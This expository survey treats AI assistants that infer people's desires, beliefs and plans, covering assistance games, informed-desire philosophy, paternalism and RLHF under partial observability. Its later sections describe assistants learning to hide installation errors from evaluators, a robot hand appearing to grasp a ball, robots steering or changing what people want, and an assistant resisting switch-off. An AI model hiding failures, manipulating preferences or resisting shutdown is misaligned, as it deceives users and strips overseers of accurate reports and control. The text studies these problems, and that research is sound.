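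| What the robot assumes | What it drops | Bring | Tell | Silent | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her beliefs are true | Tea now | −4 | −1 | **0** | −1.5 |
| She wants tea | Coffee | **5.3** | 3.7 | 0 | 5.2 |
| She will act on her wish at once | Cleaning first | **5.3** | 3.7 | 0 | 5.2 |

A robot that assumes her beliefs are true stays silent, because someone who wanted tea and knew where it was would be walking to B. A robot that is sure she wants tea, or sure she has no other plan, brings it. None of these three robots asks her. Under the original probabilities, staying silent is worth 3.5 less than asking, while bringing the tea is worth only 0.5 less, so ignoring false beliefs is by far the worst mistake in this example.

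We can work out how much an answer is worth by comparing the best the robot could do if it knew the truth with the best it can do without knowing:

$$\sum_h P(h)\,\max_a U(a,h) \;-\; \max_a \sum_h P(h)\,U(a,h)$$

Here *h* is an explanation, *a* is an action other than asking, and *U*(*a*, *h*) is the value of that action if the explanation is true. If the robot knew the truth, it would gain 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 5. Without knowing, it can get 3. The answer is therefore worth 2, and the robot should ask only if asking lowers its payoff by less than 2.

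The result also depends on the numbers in other ways. If the penalty for asking were below about 1.3, every robot would ask except the one that assumes true beliefs, so being wrongly sure of Ana's desire or her plan would do no harm. The robot should just bring the tea if the penalty for an unwanted cup were below 3 instead of 4, or if the first explanation had a probability above 0.625. Ana might also be glad to hear about the tea even while she is cleaning, but changing that value would not affect the choice, because a robot that asked could also tell her.

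Waiting could be better than asking. If the robot could tell what Ana wanted by watching her open A, and the delay reduced the value of bringing the tea from 10 to 8, waiting would be worth 4.

What the robot asks also matters. "Do you want tea?" rules out coffee but not cleaning, and the answer raises the expected payoff by only 1. If asking lowers the payoff by 1.5, the robot would do better to bring the tea than to ask. "Shall I bring you the tea now?" takes her no more time and separates the case that matters from the other two.

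### Assistance games

An assistance game is a general model of this situation. A human and a machine act in a shared world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. Alan Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014 under the name "hidden-goal MDPs". Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who later developed inverse reward design, described it as a game between two players in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Both players try to maximize

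$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

Here *π<sub>H</sub>* and *π<sub>R</sub>* are the policies of the human and the robot, *s<sub>t</sub>* is the state of the world at step *t*, and the two *a*'s are their actions. The objective is *θ*, which the human can use to choose her actions but the robot cannot see. The factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

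The robot's reward is what the human actually gains, even if its guess about her objective is wrong. It therefore has a reason to learn more about *θ*, just as the kitchen robot had a reason to ask, and the human has a reason to teach it. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarizes two of the original results. Finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a single-agent POMDP, and a human who acts as she would alone generally does worse than one who takes the robot's learning into account.

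For example, Ana needs both a kettle and a tea strainer, and fetching them takes equally long in either order. If she were alone, the order wouldn't matter. With a robot watching, she should fetch the strainer first, because someone making coffee would also want the kettle.

Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that having the person teach the robot can be much more efficient than having the robot imitate the person. But he also studied a case where the human's actions served only as messages to the robot. This could work as well as any method, or arbitrarily badly if the robot decoded the messages differently from how the human encoded them. If Ana picks up the strainer only because it is in her way, a robot that expects to be taught will take this as a message she didn't intend.

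The original game covers uncertainty about desire. Both players see the whole state of the world, so Ana could not be wrong about the tea. The game also has no variable for a plan she has settled on.

It also assumes that she knows what she wants. Chan (2017), in *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, drops this assumption with an example in which a person has either tea or coffee each morning. She gets 1 point for the drink she prefers and 0 for the other, and she loses 0.1 points if she makes it herself. The robot can make a drink before she wakes up or leave it to her.

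If she knows which she prefers, the robot should watch for one day and then make the same drink every morning. But if she doesn't know yet, her first choice is a guess. If the robot copied it forever, she would get an average of 0.5 points a day, although she could get 0.9 by herself. The robot should instead make her a drink on the first day so she learns what she likes, let her make one on the second so it learns from her, and take over after that. She then gets 1 point a day. Chan admits that the example is unrealistic, but it shows that the same observed choice can call for different help depending on how well the person knows her own preferences.

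### A larger game

Until recently, assistance games had fewer than 20 possible objectives. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with about 10<sup>400</sup> possible objectives in a version of the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. Both players gain a point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose a point for each mistake.

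Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and it built almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to let the person do the building. It had to learn what the person wanted and how to act on it at the same time, from a reward that also depended on the person's actions. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks made it slightly more helpful. The researchers warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from acting in order to do the work itself.

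AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by simulating possible sequences of moves. In those games a program can calculate the result of each move, but here the result depends on the person's hidden plan and next actions, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both. For every location in the world, the network gives a probability for each type of block that might belong there. AssistanceZero then uses the network's predictions to search through possible moves.

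Training also required a simulated person. Models that assumed people choose nearly optimally, including one that approximated noisy rationality, built houses much faster than real players and predicted their moves badly. The researchers instead combined planning with imitation of five people they had recorded. Working alone, this simulated person took 245 actions to build 90 per cent of a house. With AssistanceZero, it took 179 actions and the pair built 93 per cent. With an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, it still took 241 actions.

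In the user study, each participant built the same house five times: once for practice, then once alone and once with each of three helpers, in random order. They rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7, and an expert human at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would break the others.

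This is good evidence that a helper can act usefully while it is still very unsure what someone wants. It provides little evidence about uncertainty over beliefs, because both players could see every block and the person had the plan in front of her.

### When each side sees only part of the world

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies a human and an assistant who each receive their own observations, which may be incomplete. The human can therefore be unsure about the world, and the assistant may know something she doesn't. Emmons and colleagues proved that even an assistant that shares her goals will sometimes keep information from her.

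They say that an action interferes with her observations if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the same reward but given her a more informative signal. They found three reasons why a perfectly aligned assistant might take such an action.

The first reason for a robot to interfere with what a person can observe is to send a message. If a robot cannot speak and knows that one of two tins of tea has gone stale, it could hide the label on the stale tin. Ana could no longer read the label, but if she knew the robot's habits, she would learn which tin to avoid. When Emmons and colleagues considered the assistant's policy as a whole instead of each action, they proved that there is always an optimal solution that avoids interference. However, that solution may require the human to communicate in an unnatural way.

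An assistant may also interfere with what the human sees to find out what she prefers. If Ana can see that only coffee is left, she will choose coffee whatever she likes best. If the robot hides this from her, it can learn from her choice which drink to buy. This incentive arises when the human considers only the immediate reward of her choices. It disappears if she plays optimally or can tell the assistant what she prefers.

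The third reason is that a noisily rational person may make more mistakes when she knows more. Suppose β is 1, and tea is better for Ana than coffee by either 2 or 6, with equal probability. If she doesn't know which, she expects an advantage of 4 and chooses tea with probability 0.98. If she finds out, she chooses it with probability 0.88 when the advantage is 2 and almost always when it is 6. Tea is better for her in both cases, but finding out makes her less likely overall to choose it, and her average gain over coffee falls from 3.93 to 3.87.

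This last result is a reason for caution about the choice rule as well as the assistant. Real people may not make more errors just because a difference in value shrinks from 4 to 2, and a robot that hid facts from them based on that modelling assumption would be patronizing them. Emmons and colleagues also show that if the human knows the assistant's policy, interference makes her less certain but does not bias her beliefs. Ana is unlikely to know her robot's policy in that much detail.

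*The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley thesis on the same games, adds that incomplete observations make it harder to design assistants that let people switch them off. If the robot has seen something Ana hasn't, it may conclude that she is making a mistake by trying to switch it off.

These games cover desires and beliefs. They can also represent a person who sticks to a plan, since her policy may depend on everything she has seen and done. But her objective is the only hidden fact about her that the game includes, so a designer who wanted the robot to infer her plan would have to add that to the game.

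*Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) modelled a different kind of false belief, about what the robot can do. A person and a robot had to complete a shopping list that only the person knew and could not communicate, and each was unable to pick up certain items. If the person left an item on the shelf, she might not want it, might be unable to lift it, or might expect the robot to get it. The robot therefore estimated her goal, her abilities and her beliefs about what it could do together. It could also deliberately show her that it was unable to do something. In simulations and a study with 28 people, this led to better results than a standard planner that did not model ability. The paper calls the person's goal her "intention", but it is a fixed objective, so the model would not fit a person who had postponed part of the shopping.

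### Robots that look for information

A helper can reduce its uncertainty by talking. *GOMA* turns its comparison of the person's plans with and without a piece of news, *s<sub>n</sub>*, into a score:

$$R(\text{share } s_n) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbb{E}[\pi_H \text{ after hearing } s_n] \,\big\|\, \mathbb{E}[\pi_H \text{ before}]\big) - C$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. *C* is the penalty for speaking. The averages are over what the person might believe and want. Silence scores 0, so the robot speaks only if the expected change in her plan is large enough.

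In the kitchen example, suppose that if Ana wants tea, she would walk to A with probability 0.88 before hearing that the tea has moved and 0.08 afterwards. If the robot is sure she wants tea, the divergence is about 1.7. If it is sure she wants coffee, the news changes nothing and the divergence is 0. If it thinks tea and coffee are equally likely, the divergence is about 0.5. With a penalty of 1 for speaking, the robot would tell her only if it was fairly confident that she wanted tea.

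This is a convenient substitute for expected utility, but it ignores the stakes. News that makes Ana change course to save a few seconds scores the same as news that makes her change course to avoid a burn.

The robot can also ask questions, and it scores each one by how much the answer would change its own plan. It can only ask about the world, such as where the plates are, so it cannot ask Ana whether she wants tea.

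The researchers compared *GOMA* with an assistant that told people about any object whose location they didn't know, relevant or not. That assistant is close to a helper that models only people's beliefs. With simulated people in a household simulator, it did slightly better than an assistant that never spoke, because it occasionally mentioned something useful. With 12 real participants it did no better, because they stopped paying attention to it. *GOMA* was the fastest with both groups. Another assistant, based on a language model, inferred goals in the same way as *GOMA* but talked mainly about its own tasks, and participants thought it did not understand what they wanted. The researchers have not yet tried the method on a physical robot.

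A robot can also gather information without speaking. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, have the robot steer people towards what they call critical decision points. These are situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. The robot measures how revealing a situation is by adding up the disagreement between each pair of goals:

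$$M(s,H) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar{\pi}_{g_i}(\cdot \mid s, H),\, \bar{\pi}_{g_j}(\cdot \mid s, H)\big)$$

Here *s* is the situation, *H* is what has happened so far, and *π̄* gives the probability of each next action for someone with that goal. *D* measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. While Ana is walking to A, all three explanations predict another step towards it, so *M* is 0. Once the door is open, each explanation predicts a different action: she will reach for the coffee, reach for a cloth or look around for the tea. If *D* is 1 when two predictions have nothing in common, *M* is then 3.

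The robot looks several moves ahead and weighs how much each possible future reveals about the person against how well it serves the task. In one cooking example, a person could be making salad or stew. The robot fetches the remaining ingredients, which both dishes need, but doesn't put them in the bowl or the pan. The person then has to commit to a dish by adding the kale to one or the other. With Ana, the robot might fill the kettle, which helps with both tea and coffee, and then watch what she reaches for.

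In simulations with 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average, this robot and its simulated partner needed 0.70 extra steps. A robot that mainly tried to gain as much information as possible needed 7.02 extra steps and tended to fetch specific ingredients that turned out to be wrong. Another robot, which updated its beliefs about the goal without steering the person, needed 11.0 extra steps. The method also did better in two trials with a real robot arm, but one of the researchers played the human and described each action aloud.

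The simulated cooks always took valid steps towards one recipe from a list that the robot knew, and they never changed their minds. Real people may be harder to steer, and they may not want to be steered. The robot works out what someone is making partly by doing the steps that several dishes share, so that the steps left for the person reveal the dish. Ana can refuse to answer a question, but she may not notice that the robot has arranged the kitchen to find out what she wants.

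The method allows for people reaching one goal in several ways, such as adding toppings in a different order. But its formula keeps giving every way the same weight, whatever the person has already done. It is meant to identify the dish, and it averages over the person's possible plans for making it.

| Model | Desire | Belief | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Unknown to the robot | The person sees everything | Not included |
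| Chan | Unknown to both | She is unsure what she likes | Not included |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Unknown to the robot | The person sees everything | Not included, but the program predicts her next action |
| Emmons and colleagues | Unknown to the robot | The person may see only part of the world | Possible only as a pattern in her policy |
| Lee and colleagues | Unknown to the robot | What she thinks the robot can do | Not included |
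| *GOMA* | Inferred, unless given | Where she thinks objects are | Predicted from her goal and beliefs |
| Ghose and colleagues, cooking | Unknown to the robot | The person sees everything | Several plans for each goal, averaged |

### Is intention redundant?

None of these models has a separate variable for what the person has decided to do. Their designers could argue that the variable is unnecessary, because a robot that knew exactly what Ana believed and wanted could calculate what she would do. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a proof that, in the original game, the human has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and her objective.

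But this is a fact about ideal players. When Laidlaw and colleagues modelled real players, they predicted the next action better if they used the player's earlier actions as well as the state and the plan of the house. This may be because players were carrying on with what they had started. But earlier actions would also reveal a player's skill, which varied, so the result doesn't show that commitment was responsible.

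We could also describe the third explanation of Ana's walk as a desire for a clean table before her tea. The robot would still need to give this case its own probability, and asking would still be best, so the objection is only about what to call the case.

A separate variable can still be useful. If Ana has settled on cleaning and, as Bratman argued, people rarely reconsider without new information, the robot can predict that she will finish the table even if she starts to want tea a little more. A robot that recalculated her best action from her desires at every moment would predict that she would put down the cloth. If her flatmate has already wiped the table, she no longer has a reason to clean it and will probably want the tea at once. A detailed enough model of her desires and planning habits could make the same predictions, but an engineer may find it easier to represent the plan directly.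 The experiments with these models did not compare helpers with and without such a variable, so whether it makes a helper better is still an open question.

### Is the inference too hard?

Ten possible goals and 20 possible beliefs give 200 combinations. Adding five possible plans raises the number to 1,000, and the robot also has to decide how to act under each. Finding the best pair of policies in a partially observable assistance game is NEXP-hard in general, so no method can solve every such game in time that grows only polynomially with the game's size.

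The proof concerns exact solutions to the worst cases, and researchers have found several ways to make particular games easier to solve. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the fact that the human in the original game knows everything. This reduced the complexity of solving the game by an exponential factor and let them relax the assumption that the human is rational. Chan suggests treating the human's policy as fixed, which leaves only the robot's problem to solve. Ghose and colleagues consider only the five most likely actions at each step and look four steps ahead.

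AssistanceZero uses an approximation that keeps separate probabilities for each location in the house. These cannot express that two walls are either both stone or both wood, although the network's prediction for one wall can change after a block is placed in the other. Separate estimates of Ana's belief and desire had the same drawback when she opened cupboard A.

A helper can also save effort by ignoring differences that don't affect its choice. In the kitchen example, the robot should respond the same way whether Ana wants coffee or is cleaning first. To choose among its four actions, it therefore needs only the probability that she wants tea now and is looking in the wrong place. It has to consider the other two explanations to estimate that probability, but it doesn't have to tell them apart.

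### Helping without inferring goals

Some kinds of help are useful whatever the person wants. Empowerment measures how much control someone has over what happens next. Formally, it is the largest amount of information that a person's actions could carry about the resulting state. If each action has a definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about. If Ana can bring about three, her empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the robot unlocks a drawer and makes a fourth possible, it rises to 2 bits. A robot that tries to increase her empowerment will clear obstacles and fetch things down from high shelves without needing to know what she wants.

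Empowerment is a reasonable fallback when a helper knows very little about someone. But moving the tea from A to B leaves the same number of things within Ana's reach, so a robot that counted physical possibilities would detect no problem, even though Ana doesn't know which cupboard to open. Empowerment also counts options she doesn't care about, and at some point she wants to stop choosing and drink her tea.

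Another approach is to improve what a person is already doing. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick and the robot adjusts her commands:

$$a = \alpha\, a_R + (1 - \alpha)\, a_H$$

Here *a<sub>H</sub>* is her command, *a<sub>R</sub>* is the robot's suggestion, and *α* sets how much influence the robot has. Many systems choose the suggestion by guessing her goal. Others make shaky commands more like an expert's without estimating a goal. According to *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), these methods are good at improving single actions but cannot plan a series of steps and may struggle with tasks unlike those they trained on. Such a system could help Ana guide the arm steadily to cupboard A even though the tea is not there.

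Fu and colleagues infer goals without assuming that the robot has a complete list of them. A language model generates plausible goals for the scene, such as opening the oven, and adds new ones as the scene changes. The robot then raises the probability of each goal that fits the person's joystick movements. It helps only when one goal has a probability above 0.8, and it sets *α* to 0.1, so she can easily overrule it. If her movements don't fit any of the goals, the robot gives her back full control.

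Twelve people tried this system and three alternatives, and 11 liked it best. With it, they completed tasks about as quickly and as often as when they steered the arm without help, but spent less of that time at the joystick. One alternative committed to a single guess about the person's goal and carried out the whole task by itself. Participants complained that it kept interrupting them to do the wrong task.

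## When what someone wants rests on a false belief

A robot that has worked out what a person wants may still not know what to do, since she may want it only because of a false belief. Bernard Williams (1979), in *Internal and external reasons*, described a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the liquid in front of him is gin, when it is actually petrol. Does he have a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it?

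Williams, a British philosopher, thought the natural answer was that the man has no reason to drink the petrol, although he thinks he has. If he drinks it, we can still explain why by what he wanted and what he believed, and he will have acted rationally given his false belief. The same is true of Ana when she walks to the wrong cupboard. Her mistake is harmless, but a helper that simply passed the man the tonic would be helping him drink petrol.

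### What the man wants

Williams noted that we can describe the man's desire in two ways. He wants to drink gin, and he wants to drink what is in this bottle. His desire for gin does not depend on his false belief, but he wants what is in the bottle only because he thinks it is gin.

A final desire is a desire for something for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is for something as a means to something else. If the man wants gin for its own sake, his desire for the contents of the bottle is instrumental, and it will disappear when he smells the petrol. But he may want the gin only to calm his nerves, in which case his desire for gin is instrumental too, and a walk might do just as well.

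We can also separate wanting a thing from wanting it under a description. The man wants a liquid that is in fact petrol, but he wants it under the description "gin" and would refuse it under the description "petrol". Final desires can also go wrong in this way. Suppose Ana wants to keep her grandmother's mug purely because it was her grandmother's. Last year her flatmate broke it and secretly replaced it with an identical one. Ana wants to keep the mug that is now on the shelf, but only under the description "my grandmother's mug", which doesn't fit it.

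A helper should usually go by the description of an object that explains why the person wants it. But the helper can't tell which description that is just from seeing the person reach for a bottle. A man who reaches for petrol may know what it is and want it for his lawnmower.

### Three policies

Suppose the man asks a robot to pass him the bottle, and the robot believes it contains petrol. The robot could do as he asks, correct his belief, or act on what it thinks he would want if he knew the facts.

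| Situation | Do as asked | Correct the belief | Act on the informed desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| He thinks the petrol is gin and has time to listen | He drinks petrol | He asks for gin instead | He gets gin, if the robot is right about what he would want |
| He is already raising a glass of it to his lips | He drinks petrol | The warning may come too late | The robot takes the glass away |
| He wants petrol for his lawnmower | He gets petrol | He hears something he already knows | He gets gin, if the robot assumes he is thirsty |
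| The robot is wrong, and the bottle contains gin | He gets gin | He can check and overrule the robot | He doesn't get the gin he asked for |

Correcting the man's belief is the best general policy, because it leaves the decision to him and the robot doesn't have to know whether he would like whisky as a substitute. It fails when there is no time to talk or when he cannot understand the warning. The robot can then reasonably take the glass away, because it can be almost certain that he does not want to drink petrol.

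The third policy becomes harder to justify as the robot has to guess more. Williams allowed that someone can have a reason to act without knowing it, because he is unaware of a fact that would move him. But he thought the fact has to be fairly closely connected to the action. Otherwise, we should say only that the person would have a reason if he knew the fact. The fact that a liquid is petrol is clearly close enough. It is less clear that a robot should hide Ana's biscuits because she would give them up if she read ten books on nutrition.

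### Informed desires

Some philosophers have based theories of what is good for a person on the third policy. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive or arise when the person repeatedly and vividly considered the relevant available information, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Peter Railton (1986) proposed that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were fully informed and made no errors of reasoning. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to have clear liquids. The informed preferences on Gabriel's list are a similar idea.

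These theories give the right answer about the petrol. One objection to them is that full information may turn someone into a different sort of person. If Ana had tasted every tea, she might find her usual brand undrinkable, but that is no reason to take it away from her now. Railton's wording partly answers this objection, because it concerns what the informed person would want for her uninformed self. An expert Ana could recognize that the ordinary Ana enjoys her usual tea.

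Michael Smith illustrated the difference with Gary Watson's example of a squash player who has just lost and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent. A calm and rational version of him would walk over and shake hands, but would advise the angry player to leave at once, since he might throw a punch if he got close. A helper should therefore treat the informed version of a person as an adviser and not as an example to copy.

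Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that this goes far enough. If full information changes a person's character, she may have no reason to trust the adviser it produces. David Sobel (1994) also argued that a person's fully informed self might see her actual life as we would see life after a serious brain injury, and conclude that she would be better off dead. Theorists can respond by requiring the adviser to care about the actual person, or by supplying only the information that bears on the decision in front of her. The second response suits a household robot, which only needs to know what Ana would want if she knew where the tea was.

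It may also be unclear what an informed person would want. David Velleman (1988) argued against Brandt that the same facts can affect people differently depending on how someone presents them. The order may matter too. Ana may like a cheap tea if she tries it before an expensive one but not if she tries it after, even though she has tasted the same two teas either way. One reply is that the answer can still be definite in some cases. The man will not want to drink the petrol, however someone tells him what it is. Where the answer does depend on the presentation, the helper has no informed desire to act on, so it should ask.

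David Enoch (2005) asked why informed desires should count for more than actual ones. We trust an expert about the age of a painting because there is a fact about its age and the expert is more likely to get it right. But if a person's desires are what make things good for her, there is no such fact for the extra information to reveal. Sobel (2009) replied that information lets people respond to a thing as it really is. The gin drinker example supports this reply, since the drinker already dislikes petrol and only needs to know that he has petrol.

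### Paternalism

The most practical worry is that a helper could override everything Ana says while claiming to obey her. Isaiah Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that once rulers claim to know what people's "real" selves want, they can ignore what people say and coerce them in the name of those "real" selves.

Defenders of informed-desire theories can answer that what is good for someone is a separate question from who may act on it. John Stuart Mill discussed who may act in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, an official may pull him back. This doesn't really infringe his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only dangerous, Mill thought the official should usually just warn him, since only the man himself can judge whether the crossing is worth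 the risk. Joel Feinberg later called pulling the man back in the first case soft paternalism. Soft paternalism prevents choices that are not really voluntary, for example because they rest on a mistake, whereas hard paternalism also overrides choices people make knowingly.

Under soft paternalism, the robot may take away the petrol, but it may not switch Ana to decaffeinated tea when she knows that caffeine keeps her awake and wants it anyway.

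Two other cases from Williams show the limits of serving an informed desire. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of reasoning from what he cares about would lead him to enlist. Williams thought it very plausible that all claims of this kind are false. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, suggests that philosophers have universally misunderstood Williams's argument for this conclusion, which looks weak on the standard readings. But even if the family are right, a helper that sent Owen to the army would not be doing what he would want if he knew the facts.

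The other case is a person who needs medicine but consistently denies any interest in his health. Williams accepted that such a person may not be mistaken, and that if so he has no reason, in Williams's sense, to take the medicine. He added that we are seldom sure of this, and often think that "really at some level he must want to be well". A doctor may be right to think so, but a robot that always made this assumption could never accept a refusal.

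### Correcting a belief and changing a desire

If the robot tells the man that the bottle contains petrol, he stops wanting what is in it because he now has a true belief, and he still wants gin. The robot could instead persuade him that gin is disgusting. He would then also stop wanting the bottle, but the robot would have changed his desire for gin, which he wanted for its own sake.

A helper may have an incentive to change what people want if its reward depends on whether their desires are satisfied. Suppose Ana wants tea and there is none left. The robot gets 1 point if, by the end of the evening, she has the drink she wants at that time. If it goes to the shop, it has a 70 per cent chance of finding tea. If it stays and tries to talk her into preferring coffee, it has a 90 per cent chance of success, so its expected reward is higher if it tries to change her mind.

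We could instead score the robot by what she wanted at the start of the evening, so that changing her mind would not raise its score. But if the score included instrumental desires, it would also reward a robot for handing over the petrol, which was what the man wanted at the start. If it included only final desires, the robot would keep bringing Ana tea after she had tried coffee and found she liked it better.

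There is no sharp line between the two kinds of influence. According to Williams, people can gain or lose a desire just by imagining more concretely what satisfying it would be like, and he counted this as part of ordinary deliberation. A robot could help Ana do this by describing coffee to her. But it could also describe only the best coffee and the worst tea, without saying anything false. One possible check is whether the robot would have told her the same facts if doing so had made its job harder.

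If the robot is rewarded when Ana reports that she is satisfied, it can also give her decaffeinated tea and let her think it is ordinary tea.

### Feedback from someone who sees only part of what happened

Developers face this problem when they train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators compare pairs of responses or actions, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the system learns to do whatever scores well. But evaluators judge what they believe the system did. In an early example from 2017, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes rewarded the hand for holding the ball when it was only in front of it. They liked what they saw because they believed the hand was grasping the ball, much as the man liked the petrol because he believed it was gin.

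Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what a system learns from such feedback. In one of their examples, an assistant first installs graphics drivers, which are worth 1 to the user. It can then stop, or try to install a second package, CUDA, which is worth another 10 if it works and −5 if it fails. It can also suppress error messages during the attempt. The user dislikes this, so a hidden failure is worth −6.

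The evaluator sees only a log. If the assistant hides a failure, the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after the drivers. If she thinks these two explanations are equally likely, she values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2. She values a log with a visible failure at 1 − 5 = −4. By hiding a failure, the assistant makes the true outcome worse, from −4 to −5, but raises her estimate of it from −4 to −2.

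If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the averages are as follows.

| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA with errors visible | **3.5** | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | **4.5** |

RLHF teaches the assistant to hide its errors, because standard RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as if she had seen everything. In general, it learns to maximize

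$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Here *s* is what really happened, *O*(*s*) is what the evaluator saw, and *B* gives the probability she assigns to each possible course of events *s'* after seeing *O*(*s*). *G* is how much each *s'* is worth to her. The assistant only has to learn which actions score well and doesn't need to understand or intend any of this.

In this example, the evaluator can prevent the deception by being suspicious enough. If a hidden failure is worse than a visible one by *r*, she has to assign a hidden failure a probability above 5/(5 + *r*) when she sees the ambiguous log. With *r* = 1, she has to be more than 83 per cent sure that there is a hidden failure.

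But suspicion creates a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10 per cent of the time, so the assistant should stop after the drivers. If the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that the resulting short log conceals a failure, she values it at −4.4. Trying CUDA with errors visible is worth −2.5 on average, and she values it correctly. The assistant learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, because stopping would look worse to her. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work he has done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

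They call the first problem deceptive inflation: the system scores better by making the evaluator overestimate it more. They proved that if the learned policy looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, the learned policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations and that the evaluator follows the noisy-rational rule given her beliefs.

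Lang and colleagues also ran the software examples with a simulated evaluator. In the first one, the assistant started hiding errors exactly where the formula predicted. This confirms the mathematics, but it cannot show how often real people would be fooled. They cite evidence from Wen and colleagues (2024) that RLHF can produce misleading behaviour when human evaluators have limited time.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

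If a designer knew what the evaluator believed, the program could work out what she was approving of. When she rewarded the hand in front of the ball, it would learn that she likes grasping. Lang and colleagues tested this in four versions of the software examples, again with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. Standard RLHF did not find the best policy in any of them. The version that took her beliefs into account found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck.

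In the remaining case, the assistant still hid its errors. When CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices show only the average value she places on these two kinds of success, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. A program could conclude that she loves successes with suppressed messages and hates the others, and no more comparisons of logs would prove it wrong. In the example of Ana's new tea, different combinations of belief and desire could also explain the same choice, but here the ambiguity remains even when the designer knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly.

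The method also needs a probability for every possible sequence of events, and people don't form beliefs in such detail. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré (2025) describe beliefs in terms of features instead, such as whether a piece of code is simple or has a security flaw. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to evaluate reliably. Their model uses two equations:

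$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R(\omega), \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R(\omega)$$

The first equation gives the true worth of the system's behaviour *ξ*, where *λ<sub>ω</sub>*(*ξ*) is how strongly the behaviour really has feature *ω*, and *R*(*ω*) is how much the evaluator values that feature. The second gives the score she assigns after seeing *o*, where *ε<sub>ω</sub>*(*o*) is how strongly she believes the feature is present. Her values are the same in both equations, so her scores can reveal them even when her beliefs are wrong.

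In one of the paper's examples, a child called Alice rates four stories, and the designer knows which features she notices in each.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

These four equations with four unknowns have one solution. Alice values rule-breaking at −2, non-linear plots at 2, scariness at 1 and moral lessons at −1. Without the third story, we couldn't tell how she feels about scariness unless we knew something else about her. For example, if we knew that children value scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, the other three stories would be enough.

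Ambiguity remains when different values would lead the evaluator to give all the same scores but would change the true worth of something the system could do. Lang and Forré proved that the ambiguity consists of exactly these differences in worth. It disappears if adding and subtracting multiples of the features she perceives in the examples can reproduce the true features of everything the system might do. They call a model with this property complete.

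In a second example, an evaluator rates samples of code. One contains a security flaw, but she misses it and sees no flaws in the others. Her scores therefore contain no information about how she feels about flaws, and a program could infer that she likes them. Now suppose she gives 3 to the valid code with the hidden flaw and −2 to otherwise identical code with a flaw she notices. If the designer knows that she missed the first flaw, he or she can infer from these scores that the evaluator values a flaw at −5, so the first sample is also worth −2 to her. The program can then learn what she wants even if nobody corrects her mistake.

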